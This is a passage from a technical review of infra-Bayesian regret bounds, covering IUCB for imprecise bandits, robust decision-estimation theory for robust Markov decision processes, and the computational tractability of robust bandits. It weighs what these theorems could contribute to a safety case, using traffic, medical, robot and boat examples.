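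This restriction excludes some natural hypotheses. For example, the theorem does not cover the arm that pays a coin with a probability between 0.30 and 0.45, because its hypothesis is a pair of inequalities. If the learner sees only the payout, an equation can only fix the arm's average payout exactly, and a hypothesis without an equation allows any payout. Kosoy ran into this problem in early attempts at a proof, and reports that simple bandits with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* lists the better behaviour of equations among the surprising features of infra-Bayesian learning that have no analogue in classical theory.

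The designers can partly get around the problem by treating the square of the reward, its cube and so on as further parts of the outcome, and then writing equations that relate their averages. This allows some imprecise hypotheses even when the learner sees only its reward.

### How the algorithm learns

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise UCB"), works in cycles. It maintains a confidence set, which contains every hypothesis the evidence hasn't yet ruled out.

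At the start of a cycle, IUCB finds the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value and selects the best arm under that hypothesis. So it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it.

IUCB then pulls this arm repeatedly and averages the outcomes. The average is informative even if the adversary changes the distribution every round. Each distribution must satisfy the true hypothesis's equations, which are linear, so the average outcome satisfies them too, apart from a random error roughly proportional to 1/√τ after τ pulls.

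Some hypotheses, whether or not they are in the confidence set, fit the average outcome exactly. IUCB measures how far each hypothesis in the confidence set lies from the nearest exact fit. The cycle continues until the largest of these distances is at least

2(D_Z + 1)·η/√τ,

where D_Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses and η is a setting that determines how much random error to allow for. IUCB then discards every hypothesis that lies more than η/√τ from an exact fit, and begins a new cycle with the smaller set.

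In the traffic example, the confidence set initially contains every possible pair of totals, and the most optimistic hypothesis is that nobody drives. Every setting is equally good in an empty city, so the controller might choose 50 seconds of red for the residents at both crossings, which causes 17,000 seconds of waiting a day instead of 8,000. But its traffic counts soon rule out an empty city. Suppose the confidence set later runs from 760 to 840 residents and from 180 to 220 DE cars. The most optimistic hypothesis is now 760 residents and 180 DE cars. The best setting under that hypothesis is about 19.3 seconds of red for the residents, with a worst case of 7,329 seconds. The actual total is about 8,005 seconds, only 5 seconds a day more than the benchmark, although the hypothesis is still wrong.

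The same argument works in general. While the true hypothesis remains in the confidence set, the optimistic hypothesis has a maximin value of at least V*. If the outcomes fit the optimistic hypothesis, the average reward is at least V* and the learner has no regret, even if the hypothesis is false. If the average reward stays below V*, the outcomes can't fit the hypothesis, and IUCB eventually discards it.

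The proof depends on IUCB revising its confidence set only rarely. Each revision makes the set at least 2(D_Z + 1) times narrower in some direction, which Kosoy shows removes at least 1/e², or about 13.5%, of its volume. After a limited number of such revisions, the set is too thin in that direction to cause much loss, and the same argument then applies to the remaining directions. With D_Z = 10 and typical settings, at most about 8,000 cycles in a million rounds contribute substantially to regret.

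### The bound and its parameters

For every hypothesis in the class and every adversary that obeys it, IUCB's expected regret after N rounds is

Õ((R/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√N + D_Z²·C),

where C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The number of arms doesn't appear, so the theorem allows infinitely many. IUCB only ever pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis, and the others can't affect its regret.

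Kosoy calculates the remaining parameters for a medical example. A doctor chooses a patient's doses every month and then sees which of three symptoms, A, B and C, the patient has. Earlier studies supply formulas for the probability of A, and for the probability of C given each combination of A and B. These formulas contain five unknown numbers that differ between patients. Symptom B may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the hypotheses leave its probability unspecified.

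| Parameter | What it measures | Medical example | Does a bound have to include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimensions of the space of hypotheses | 10 | Yes, at least to the first power |
| D_W | Number of equations in each hypothesis | 5 | Unknown |
| R | How much an error in the average outcome can grow when IUCB converts it into a distance between hypotheses | At most 12 | Yes |
| S | How closely the outcomes that a hypothesis allows follow from its equations, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1 | Yes |

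A simple example illustrates S. Suppose the outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, the reward is the point's horizontal coordinate, and a hypothesis fixes only the average height h. The average outcome can then lie anywhere on the horizontal line across the disc at height h, and the worst-case reward is −√(1 − h²), at the left end of the line. The worst case is 0 when h is 1, because the line touches the disc only at the top, and about −0.1 when h is 0.995. An error of 0.005 in the height therefore changes the worst case by about 0.1, or 20 times as much.

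S is the sine of the angle at which the line meets the edge of the disc. It is 1 for a line through the centre, about 0.1 at a height of 0.995, and 0 at a height of 1. Since the bound contains 1/S, it is about ten times as large for a class that includes heights up to 0.995 as for one that contains only the line through the centre. If the class includes a height of 1, the theorem gives no bound.

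Many hypotheses about probabilities avoid this difficulty. S is 1 if each hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, or of one event given another, and at least 1/k if each fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events.

The lower bounds in Kosoy's thesis show that for some families of bandits, no power-law bound can hold without R, and that the same is true of S. The square on D_Z is avoidable, however. For ordinary linear bandits, a special case of the theorem, IUCB's bound grows as D²√N, while the best possible rate is D√N. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) later reduced D_Z² to D_Z for robust linear bandits too, using a different algorithm. Nobody knows whether D_W is necessary.

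The 2024 version of the work also gives a regret bound that grows roughly as ln N instead of √N for problems in which the best arm beats the alternatives by a positive gap. The rough reason is that IUCB loses at most c√τ in a cycle of τ rounds, for some constant c. If choosing a wrong arm loses at least g per round, then gτ ≤ c√τ, so the cycle ends within c²/g² rounds. With c = 10 and g = 0.1, that is at most 10,000 rounds and a loss of at most 1,000. The gap needs a careful definition in this setting, because an adversary may give a wrong arm high rewards for arbitrarily long.

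The size condition is a serious obstacle for the patient. The factor in front of √N is 12 × 10² × 5^(5/6), or about 4,600. Rewards have a range of 2, so regret is trivially at most 2 per month. Even if we ignore the missing constants and logarithms, which would raise the bound, it stays above that limit for 5.3 million months, or about 440,000 years. Replacing D_Z² with D_Z would reduce this to about 4,400 years. IUCB might perform far better than its bound in practice, but we can't assume so in a safety case that relies on the theorem.

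### The theorem as a premise

The theorem covers an agent that runs IUCB, with η chosen for the length of the run. *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* acknowledges that this agent isn't Bayesian in any nontrivial sense. It has no prior, and its guarantee is for the worst hypothesis in the class. The agent also uses ordinary credal sets, not the generalisation that Kosoy and Appel introduced to keep an agent's plans consistent as it updates.

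The recommended η is a constant times R·D_W^(5/6)·√ln(C·D_W·N). The proof shows that a suitable constant exists but does not calculate it, so an engineer would have to derive it from the proof before configuring a system that the theorem is known to cover. Kosoy's analysis also leaves out running time, which Kosoy and Pathak study separately.

If an operator meets these requirements, a second version of the theorem bounds the regret of a single run with any chosen probability, not just the average over many hypothetical runs. This is useful to a city that will install the controller once. Reducing the chance of exceeding the bound from 1% to one in a million makes its main term only about 1.7 times as large. The theorem still constrains only the total reward, so it doesn't distinguish a thousand slightly slow days from a few terrible ones.

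The clearest gain is in membership. The controller's designers don't have to predict how residents choose between the beach and the cinema, and their hypothesis stays true even if residents change their habits in response to the lights. An ordinary bandit algorithm would need this behaviour to follow a fixed distribution.

But the part of the world that the hypothesis describes has to match it exactly. If 800 residents are expected to go out on weekdays and 900 at weekends, no hypothesis in the class is true. The designers can't write "between 750 and 900", because that is an inequality. They could drop the equation for the residents and allow up to 1,000 trips on each of the two roads, but the best guarantee they could then hope for is 10,000 seconds of waiting a day instead of 8,000. So the theorem offers little help where the designers have approximate knowledge, although it makes it easier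 for the class to contain a true hypothesis where they know nothing. Since most engineering knowledge is approximate, I think this is the theorem's most important limitation for a safety case, apart from the size of the bound.

The benchmark is the maximin value, so the guarantee is that average waiting time approaches 8,000 seconds a day or less. Several hypotheses can be true of the same world, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on all of them does at least about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. If everyone goes to the beach every day, a hypothesis that includes this fact has a worst case of 4,967 seconds, and a learner that considered it would have to approach that figure. But IUCB can't consider it alongside the original hypotheses, because every hypothesis in its class must have the same number of equations and this one needs a third equation.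 The controller could therefore make drivers wait 8,000 seconds a day all summer and have no regret. The surplus problem applies too, since time saved on easy days can offset a disaster.

The theorem doesn't address irreversibility, because an imprecise bandit has no state. The adversary can remember what the controller did and respond to it, but the credal sets never change, so the same maximin value is available every morning whatever happened the day before. A bad setting increases waiting for one day. If it caused a crash that permanently closed the DE road, the expected number of trips there would drop from 200 to zero, and a hypothesis that had been true until then would become false.

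## Robust decision-estimation theory: from bandits to episodes of several steps

An imprecise bandit suits a controller that makes one choice a day. A robot that carries parcels across an office has to make a series of choices, and each one affects what it can do next. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved a regret bound for such tasks, provided the robot starts afresh with every parcel. They derived it from a general theory of how hard it is to learn when hypotheses are credal sets. They adapted that theory from an existing one for ordinary hypotheses.

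### The price of information

The existing theory comes from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021). In each round, a learner makes a decision, then sees a reward and possibly other observations, all drawn from a distribution that is fixed for that decision. The theory assumes realizability.

Suppose a machine has two levers. Under one hypothesis, lever A pays a coin with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.5. Under the other, the probabilities are swapped. The player doesn't know which hypothesis is true and guesses 0.55 for both levers. The player can also spend a round reading a service display, which pays nothing but shows which lever is better.

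The theory measures how much a decision reveals by the squared Hellinger distance between the outcome distributions that a hypothesis and the guess predict. For two distributions p and q, this distance is 1 − Σ√(p(o)·q(o)), summed over the outcomes o. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Each decision's score is its regret minus γ times this distance, so γ is the amount of regret that one unit of information offsets.

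| Decision | Regret | Information | Score if γ = 1 | Score if γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever at random | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Read the display | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 | −2.33 |

Lower scores are better. The player should read the display when the information is valuable and keep pulling levers otherwise. UCB can't weigh information against reward because it only keeps track of rewards.

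The decision-estimation coefficient is the lowest score that the learner can be sure of. The learner chooses a probability for each decision, and an adversary then picks the hypothesis that makes the expected score highest:

dec_γ = min over p, max over M, of E[regret of a under M − γ·D²(M(a), guess(a))],

where the decision a comes from the learner's probabilities p, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance.

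Foster and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions, or E2D. In each round it forms a guess from the data so far, finds the probabilities that minimise the score, and draws a decision from them. Every round then either costs little regret or yields information. Total regret over T rounds is at most about

T·dec_γ + γ·Est,

where Est is the total error of the guesses. With finitely many hypotheses, Est is at most about the logarithm of their number.

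For a bandit with K arms, the coefficient is proportional to K/γ. Setting γ to √(K·T/Est) balances the two terms and gives a bound proportional to √(K·T·Est). Apart from the factor √Est, this is the rate that no policy can beat.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains this agreement: the same coefficient determines how much an algorithm explores and sets a lower limit on the regret of every algorithm. The first version of the coefficient left several gaps between the upper and lower bounds. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, closed all but the one due to Est. Their version replaces the price with a cutoff ε². It is the worst regret among hypotheses whose expected distance from the guess is at most ε², which the learner can hardly tell apart from the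 guess.

### What changes with credal sets

In this theory, the benchmark is the best decision for the true environment. Kosoy and Pathak identify this as the main difference from robust bandits, where the benchmark is the maximin value. Appel and Kosoy had to change the decision-estimation coefficient in three ways to fit the new benchmark.

The first change makes the distance one-way. Under one hypothesis, for example, an arm pays with a probability between 0.30 and 0.45. If the learner guesses 0.40, the hypothesis allows that value, so the distance from the guess to the hypothesis should be zero. In general, the distance from a credal set Ψ to a credal set Φ is the largest distance from any member of Ψ to Φ. It is zero whenever Φ contains Ψ, even if Φ also contains much more.

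They also changed the definition of regret. The benchmark still comes from the hypothesis, but the reward subtracted from it comes from the guess, because the true environment may give more reward than the worst case.

The third change softens the cutoff. The proof for E2D needs some control over hypotheses that lie too far from the guess to pass the cutoff, and the older version ignores these. In the new version, a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance counts with half its weight, so half of its regret enters the calculation. Appel and Kosoy call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient:

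dec_ε = min over p, max over μ, of E[V_M − r(a)], subject to E[D²(guess(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here V_M is the maximin value of hypothesis M, r(a) is the reward that the guess predicts for decision a, and μ gives the hypotheses weights that add up to at most 1. The coefficient of a class is the coefficient for the worst possible guess.

### Beliefs from a betting market

E2D still needs a good guess in every round. Appel and Kosoy get one from an algorithm they call the Robust Universal Estimator, which works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who starts with some wealth. The market's odds are the learner's guess, and the bettors gain or lose wealth as outcomes arrive.

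A bettor bets only when the market's odds contradict its hypothesis. Suppose the market gives an arm a probability of 0.50 and a hypothesis allows 0.30 to 0.45. The bettor bets as if the probability were 0.45, the nearest value its hypothesis allows. Its wealth shrinks by about 5% if the arm pays and grows by about 5% if it doesn't. This is a fair bet at the market's odds, but if the true probability is 0.40, the bettor gains about 1% per round on average. Once the market's probability falls to 0.45, the bettor stops betting because the odds no longer contradict its hypothesis.

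The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. With |H| hypotheses, each bettor starts with about 1/(2|H|) of the total, so its wealth can never grow by more than a factor of about 2|H|. The bettor of a true hypothesis gains as long as the odds contradict it, so they can't contradict it for long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared distance between the guesses and any true hypothesis is at most ln(2|H|/δ).

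A prediction can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate the reward. Suppose that under a true hypothesis an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, with half of the initial wealth, that profits whenever the market's prediction is too high. This keeps the total overestimate proportional to √T.

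The design resembles Garrabrant induction (also called logical induction), a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It sets prices that no trader in a large class of computable strategies can exploit without limit. Appel and Kosoy cite it as an inspiration, along with earlier work on forecasting. Kosoy had previously doubted that resistance to such traders was the right standard for an agent that would never face them. In this design the market is only a means of achieving low regret, so resistance to traders doesn't have to be the right standard.

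Both theories grew out of the problem of uncertainty about logic, and Kosoy finds it encouraging that they fit together in this way. So far, the link between them is mainly a shared technique. The bettors stand for hypotheses about an environment, and the theorem doesn't cover uncertainty about mathematics. Kosoy thinks the theory also needs an account of how an agent reasons about its own thinking to cover that.

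### The two bounds and the gap between them

For rewards between 0 and 1, and for every true hypothesis and every environment consistent with it, the regret of E2D is at most

2T·dec_ε + α + 2T·δ, with ε = √(β/T).

β limits the total inaccuracy of the guesses, α limits their total overestimate of the reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails.

Suppose there are a million hypotheses, a million rounds and a δ of 0.001. Then β is about 21, ε is about 0.0046, and α is about 5,400. If the coefficient is ten times ε, the bound is about 100,000, or a tenth of the maximum reward. More than 90% of that comes from the coefficient. The million hypotheses add little in this case because their number enters the bound only as a logarithm.

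Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, but it is much looser than the one for ordinary hypotheses. The table shows how the two bounds grow, leaving out constants, logarithms and the part due to forming the guesses.

| How the coefficient shrinks | Upper bound | Lower bound | The two after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | Doesn't apply | 1,000 and none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 31,600 and 1,000 |
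| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 100,000 and 31,600 |

The bounds determine whether a useful guarantee is possible. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and a good estimator exists, then E2D's regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. But when the upper bound is large, an operator often can't tell whether the problem is that hard or the bound is loose.

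For robust linear bandits, the setting of Kosoy's earlier theorem, the method explains where the improvement from D_Z² to D_Z comes from. The coefficient is at most

16·(1/S + 1)·R·√(D_W·D_Z)·ε·ln(1/ε).

This setting has infinitely many hypotheses, so the estimator uses a finite set of representatives and widens each credal set enough to cover its neighbours. This makes β roughly proportional to D_Z, and ε to √(D_Z/T). Multiplying the coefficient by T gives one factor of √D_Z from the difficulty of deciding and another from the difficulty of estimating, so regret grows in proportion to D_Z·√(D_W·T). IUCB's proof gave a bound that was larger by a further factor of D_Z.

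### Tasks with several steps

A Markov decision process is a standard model of a task with several steps. In each state, every action gives a fixed distribution over the next state and the reward. A robust Markov decision process replaces each fixed distribution with a credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set at each step. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier episodes.

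Most earlier research on learning in such models assumes that the agent trains in a simulation and that reality differs from the simulation by a limited amount. Appel and Kosoy want the agent to learn from the real environment, for which a good enough simulation may not be available.

Each episode counts as one round. The learner chooses a policy for the whole episode, then observes everything that happens. Suppose the office robot knows ten locations, has five actions and takes 20 steps to deliver a parcel. It has 5^200 deterministic policies, a number with 140 digits, so a bandit algorithm that treated them as unrelated arms would have far too many to try. But a single delivery provides information about every policy that passes through the same locations, and the decision-estimation coefficient takes this into account.

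The next difficulty is forming the guesses, because the class of all robust Markov decision processes is infinite-dimensional. Appel and Kosoy get around this with much simpler hypotheses, which they call partial halfspace processes. For each step and state, such a hypothesis specifies one recommended action and a number c. If the agent takes that action, the expected reward plus the expected value that the hypothesis assigns to the next state is at least c. The hypothesis does not constrain what happens after any other action.

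For example, suppose a hypothesis recommends going forward in the corridor, and assigns a value of 0.9 to the lift lobby and 0.4 to the corridor. There is no immediate reward, and c is 0.8. If the robot reaches the lobby with probability q and otherwise stays where it is, the promise is that 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) ≥ 0.8, so q must be at least 0.8. The hypothesis doesn't predict what happens if the robot turns left, or whether the people in the corridor will step aside today.

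Every hypothesis in the larger class has a stand-in of this form. For each state, the stand-in specifies the action with the best worst case, found by working backwards from the last step, and only the value that this action guarantees. The stand-in is true whenever the original hypothesis is, and has the same maximin value. Low regret on all the stand-ins therefore means low regret on the original class.

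With H steps per episode, n states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is at most

Õ(H·√(n³·A·T)).

The theorem requires rewards to be scaled so that, under at least one permitted behaviour of the environment, no policy's expected remaining reward exceeds 1 at any point in an episode.

### The earlier result on Markov games

Tian, Wang and colleagues had already studied an equivalent problem in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020). A player sees the state of a game and their own rewards, but not the opponent's moves. If the opponent's move selects a distribution from the credal set, the game is a robust Markov decision process. Kosoy therefore reads their theorem as an infra-Bayesian regret bound in the language of game theory.

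They also showed why the maximin value is a reasonable benchmark here. Suppose a reward depends on choosing the right one of two actions at each of H steps, and the opponent scrambles what the player sees. The player can then only guess whole sequences, as in the password game. Any algorithm that tries to match the best policy in hindsight therefore has regret proportional to the number of episodes until there have been about 2^H of them, which is about a million for 20 steps.

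Tian and colleagues' algorithm, V-OL, keeps an optimistic estimate of each state's value and gives recent episodes extra weight because the opponent may change tactics. It doesn't model the opponent, so its regret bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. This matters when there are several opponents, because the number of joint moves multiplies with each one added.

The table compares the two bounds for the office robot, with Tian and colleagues' rewards rescaled so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are only a rough guide.

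| | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after T episodes | H·(n·A)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | H·√(n³·A·T) |
| Deliveries before the bound rules out anything | 400,000 | 2 million |
| Average shortfall after 50 million deliveries | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average shortfall after a billion deliveries | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The newer bound grows more slowly, but with ten states and five actions it only becomes smaller than the older one after about 50 million deliveries, or 137 years at a thousand deliveries a day. V-OL is also computationally efficient, whereas Appel and Kosoy do not claim that their algorithm is. It is not known whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting.

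### What an operator could use

Of the seven conditions, the theorem helps most with membership, because the new algorithm, unlike IUCB, can use inequalities. An episode with one step and one state is a bandit with A arms, and the theorem allows any credal set for each arm. An engineer who knows only that a corridor is clear at least 80% of the time can now express this directly.

The states can also omit things that matter. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state can depend only on the current state and action, so a model of an office would have to include everyone's mood and plans. Here the designers can leave these out, and the adversary's choices account for their effects. Appel and Kosoy give a similar example of a household robot, whose own movements follow fairly stable probabilities while the people around it react in ways that are hard to predict.

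As long as the task has the stated form, the class always contains a true hypothesis, because one member allows anything to happen after any action. But that hypothesis has a maximin value of zero, so it guarantees nothing. An operator therefore has to justify the benchmark rather than membership in the class. To promise that 95% of parcels will eventually arrive, they have to show that some policy achieves this against everything the office might do, though they don't need to know which policy. Years of reliable deliveries by human couriers might be good evidence that one exists, if the robot can do what the couriers did.

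The learner also does better in a predictable office. If people's habits follow fixed probabilities, the class also contains a hypothesis with exactly those probabilities, so the learner has to approach the best policy for those habits. This reduces the surplus problem, but only for patterns that repeat in every episode. If a cleaner blocks the corridor on alternate days, no hypothesis in the class can represent that pattern, because the credal sets are the same every day.

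Irreversibility remains the largest gap. The theorem allows mistakes that are permanent within an episode. If the robot gets stuck in a stairwell at step 3, it earns nothing for the remaining 17 steps, and this counts in the bound as a loss of at most one parcel. But the next episode has to begin with a working robot and the same credal sets as before. If the fall breaks the robot, any hypothesis that predicted successful deliveries becomes false, as with the closed DE road.

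Two of the applications that Appel and Kosoy suggest, a self-driving car that has to take safety into account and an AI system that manages an investment portfolio, have this problem. Each trip could be an episode, but the effects of a fatal crash last beyond the trip. Similarly, a fund that loses all its money one day can't start the next day with the same capital.

Longer episodes could include more of the lasting damage, but the bound then takes much longer to become useful. It rules nothing out until there have been about H²·n³·A episodes, which is H³·n³·A individual steps. Making the episodes ten times as long multiplies the number of steps needed by a thousand, from 40 million to 40 billion for the office robot. If one episode covers the robot's whole working life, the bound never rules anything out, because there is only one episode.

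## Whether the algorithms can be run: a polynomial-time learner and a small implementation

The regret bounds so far allow the learner unlimited computing time. IUCB, for example, has to find the most optimistic hypothesis in its confidence set and then the best arm under it, and either search might take longer than the system has to decide. Kosoy and Pathak studied which robust bandits a computer can learn in a reasonable time. They found a fast algorithm for one family and showed that several slightly larger families almost certainly have none.

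A learner counts as computationally efficient here if its running time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds, T, and with the length of the problem's description. Its regret must also be at most a polynomial in that length times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above zero. Without the regret requirement, a learner could qualify by putting off an exponentially long calculation until enough rounds had passed that the calculation was short relative to T.

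### The tractable case

Suppose a learning algorithm steers a small boat. Every minute it chooses the direction and strength of the thrust, then records how far the boat has moved. The engine has a maximum power, so each thrust is a point in a disc, and so is each movement. The average northward movement is a fixed but unknown linear function of the thrust. The eastward movement depends on unmodelled currents, so the hypotheses leave it unspecified. The reward is progress towards a buoy in the north-east.

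In general, the arms and the outcomes must each fill a Euclidean ball, of any number of dimensions, and the reward must be linear. Each hypothesis is a set of equations of the form

C·y + B·x + d = 0,

where x is the arm, y is the mean outcome, and the learner doesn't know the coefficients C, B and d. The margin S from Kosoy's earlier theorem must also stay above a positive cutoff, so that the equations never confine the outcome to the very edge of the ball. For the boat, a cutoff of 0.8 limits the average northward movement to 0.6 of the maximum. Inequalities are again excluded.

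### An ellipsoid that grows

Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler algorithm, which combines the arm and the mean outcome into a single list of numbers, (1, x, y). All the lists that the true hypothesis allows lie in one flat subspace, and the learner has to discover enough of this subspace to choose well. Without noise, each surprising observation would reveal a new direction in the subspace. Real observations are noisy, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations it treats as possible and stretches it as evidence comes in.

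This algorithm starts with almost no outcomes and adds those that the adversary has shown to be possible, whereas IUCB starts with every hypothesis and discards those that don't fit. The algorithm is still optimistic, because an arm's worst case looks better when the learner considers fewer bad outcomes. The adversary may never use some directions, but then the learner loses nothing by not knowing about them.

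The algorithm plays one arm throughout each block of n rounds. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the algorithm tries that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst case over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. At the end of the block it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm stretches the ellipsoid to include that average.

With a million rounds, the recommended block length is T^(2/3), or 10,000 rounds. An average of 10,000 outcomes has an error of about 0.01, so a block without a surprise adds about 0.01 regret per round, or 100 in total. There are at most 100 such blocks, so together they add at most about 10,000. A block with a surprise can add about 10,000, but each surprise increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of surprises grows only with the logarithm of n. Ignoring constants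 and logarithms, total regret is about T^(2/3).

This wastes time when an arm is obviously worse than expected, because the learner still plays it for the full 10,000 rounds. The improved algorithm can stop early. It also considers every outcome in the ball, and gives each arm the score

min over y of [r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y)],

where r is the reward and p is a squared distance that equals 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid. An outcome far outside the ellipsoid therefore counts as a threat only if it would be very bad. The learner plays the arm with the highest score, and ends the block once n·p reaches 1, where n is now the number of rounds played so far in the block and p is measured at their average outcome.

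If p is 0.01, the block ends after 100 rounds, and if p is 0.0001, it ends after 10,000. Either way, the surprise adds at most about λ to the regret. The remaining error adds about 1/λ per round. With λ set to √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds, each block adds about 1,000 and the remaining error adds another 1,000 over the whole run. The number of blocks grows only logarithmically, so total regret is roughly proportional to √T, and no learner can improve on that rate. Kosoy and Pathak say that the language model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from their notes, and that they proved the warm-up bound and the hardness results mostly themselves.

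### What polynomial time buys

The learner still has to maximise a score that is a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation under six quadratic constraints. A ball of any dimension needs only one such constraint, so the number stays at six for larger problems. Daniel Bienstock had already found a polynomial-time method for problems with any fixed number of such constraints. The boat would need to run this method fewer than 100 times in a million rounds, because it chooses a new arm only at the start of a block.

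This theorem satisfies the coverage condition better than the IUCB theorem, where the engineer has to work out a constant from the proof. Here, λ is √T rounded up, and the learner doesn't need to know S. The proof also allows for rounding errors in the solver, which add at most 1 to the total regret.

The size condition is as much of a problem as before. For the boat, with S at least 0.8 and rewards between −1 and +1, the theorem's explicit constants give a bound that rules out nothing for the first 380 billion rounds, or about 720,000 years at one decision a minute. The bound is this loose mainly because of its allowance for random error. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

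### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes to the tractable case make learning NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, including many that people have failed for decades to solve quickly.

| Change | Where it would arise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The outcomes form a simplex (lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1) | Each round ends in one of several events, and the mean outcome is a list of their probabilities | NP-hard |
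| The arms form a polytope, such as a cube | Several dials, each with its own upper and lower limit | NP-hard |
| The arms form a simplex | Mixtures of a few basic options | Polynomial time, using a standard adversarial bandit algorithm |
| The coefficients C depend on the arm | The thrust changes how the northward and eastward movements are related | NP-hard |

The proof for the cube uses MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point i has a number x_i between −1 and +1, and an arm is a choice of all these numbers. The outcome is a vector in a ball of radius 1, with one coordinate for each link and an extra coordinate s, which is the reward. The hypothesis fixes the mean of each link's coordinate at γ(x_i − x_j), where i and j are the points the link joins and γ is 1/(4m) for a network with m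 links.

The hypothesis leaves s open, so the adversary makes it as low as the ball allows. The worst-case reward is therefore

−√(1 − γ²·Σ(x_i − x_j)²),

with the sum taken over all links. Setting linked dials further apart leaves the adversary less room. The best arm turns every dial fully one way or the other, and each link between the two groups then adds 4 to the sum. In a triangle, for example, the best split cuts two of the three links and has a worst case of about −0.972, compared with −1 if all the dials agree. Finding the best arm is the same as finding the largest cut.

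So far there is nothing to learn, because the hypothesis is known, but a fast learner could still be used to find the largest cut. We could run it against a simulated adversary and take the arm from a randomly chosen round. If regret is low, this arm is probably close to the best. The number of cut links is a whole number, so cuts of different sizes have values at least 1/(8m²) apart, and an arm close enough to the best identifies a largest cut. The number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network, so a fast learner would solve MAX-CUT quickly.

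Learning can be hard even when it's easy to find the best arm for a known hypothesis. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's examples, each hypothesis specifies a group of k people who all know one another and leaves all other acquaintances unspecified. The learner proposes a group of k people every round, and its reward is the fraction of pairs in that group who are acquainted. Someone who knew the hypothesis would propose the group it specifies. But if the adversary shows the learner the same full map of acquaintances every round, the learner can achieve low regret only by finding k mutual acquaintances in the map, which is NP-hard. Unlike the learner in the password game, this one has the information it needs after the first round and lacks only the time to search it.

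These results concern the worst cases and how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a particular city or patient may still be easy to handle. But both of Kosoy's earlier examples fall outside the tractable case. Each traffic light has its own shortest and longest red time, so the settings form a box, and the waiting time isn't linear in them. The probabilities of the patient's symptoms form a simplex. A slow search may be acceptable with three symptoms, which give only eight combinations, but thirty symptoms give more than a billion.

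### A working agent without a theorem

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The learner handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no states. Unlike IUCB, it uses Kosoy and Appel's generalised credal sets.

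Each member of such a set consists of a probability distribution, a weight and an offset. The value a member gives a plan is the weight times the plan's expected reward, plus the offset, which records value from events that could have happened but didn't. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 under distribution P and 0.2 under distribution Q, and the agent's plan earns 1 if the coin lands tails. After the coin lands heads, P has a weight of 0.8 and an offset of 0.2, while Q has a weight of 0.2 and an offset of 0.8.

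The agent then rescales both so that the worst case is 0 for a plan that always earns 0, and 1 for a plan that always earns 1. P ends up with a weight of 1 and no offset, and Q with a weight of 0.25 and an offset of 0.75. Q now has less influence on the worst case, because heads was unlikely under Q. If the agent had ignored the tails branch and conditioned each distribution separately, it would have given both full weight and might have abandoned a plan it had good reason to make before the toss. The update is linear, so the program only needs to store the corners of the set.

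To check the code, Aryal and colleagues gave their agent and an ordinary Bayesian agent the same hypotheses and uniform prior. When their agent's set has only one member, there is no worst case to consider, so the two agents should behave identically. With matching random seeds, they did so in all four two-armed bandits tested.

The next experiment involves Knightian uncertainty, which an agent has no basis for expressing as a probability. Arm 1 pays a coin with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Within these ranges, both probabilities may change in any way every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 coins per round. A Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better pulls arm 1 and may average only 0.3. But this Bayesian has an unusually bad prior, and the paper acknowledges that one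 with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

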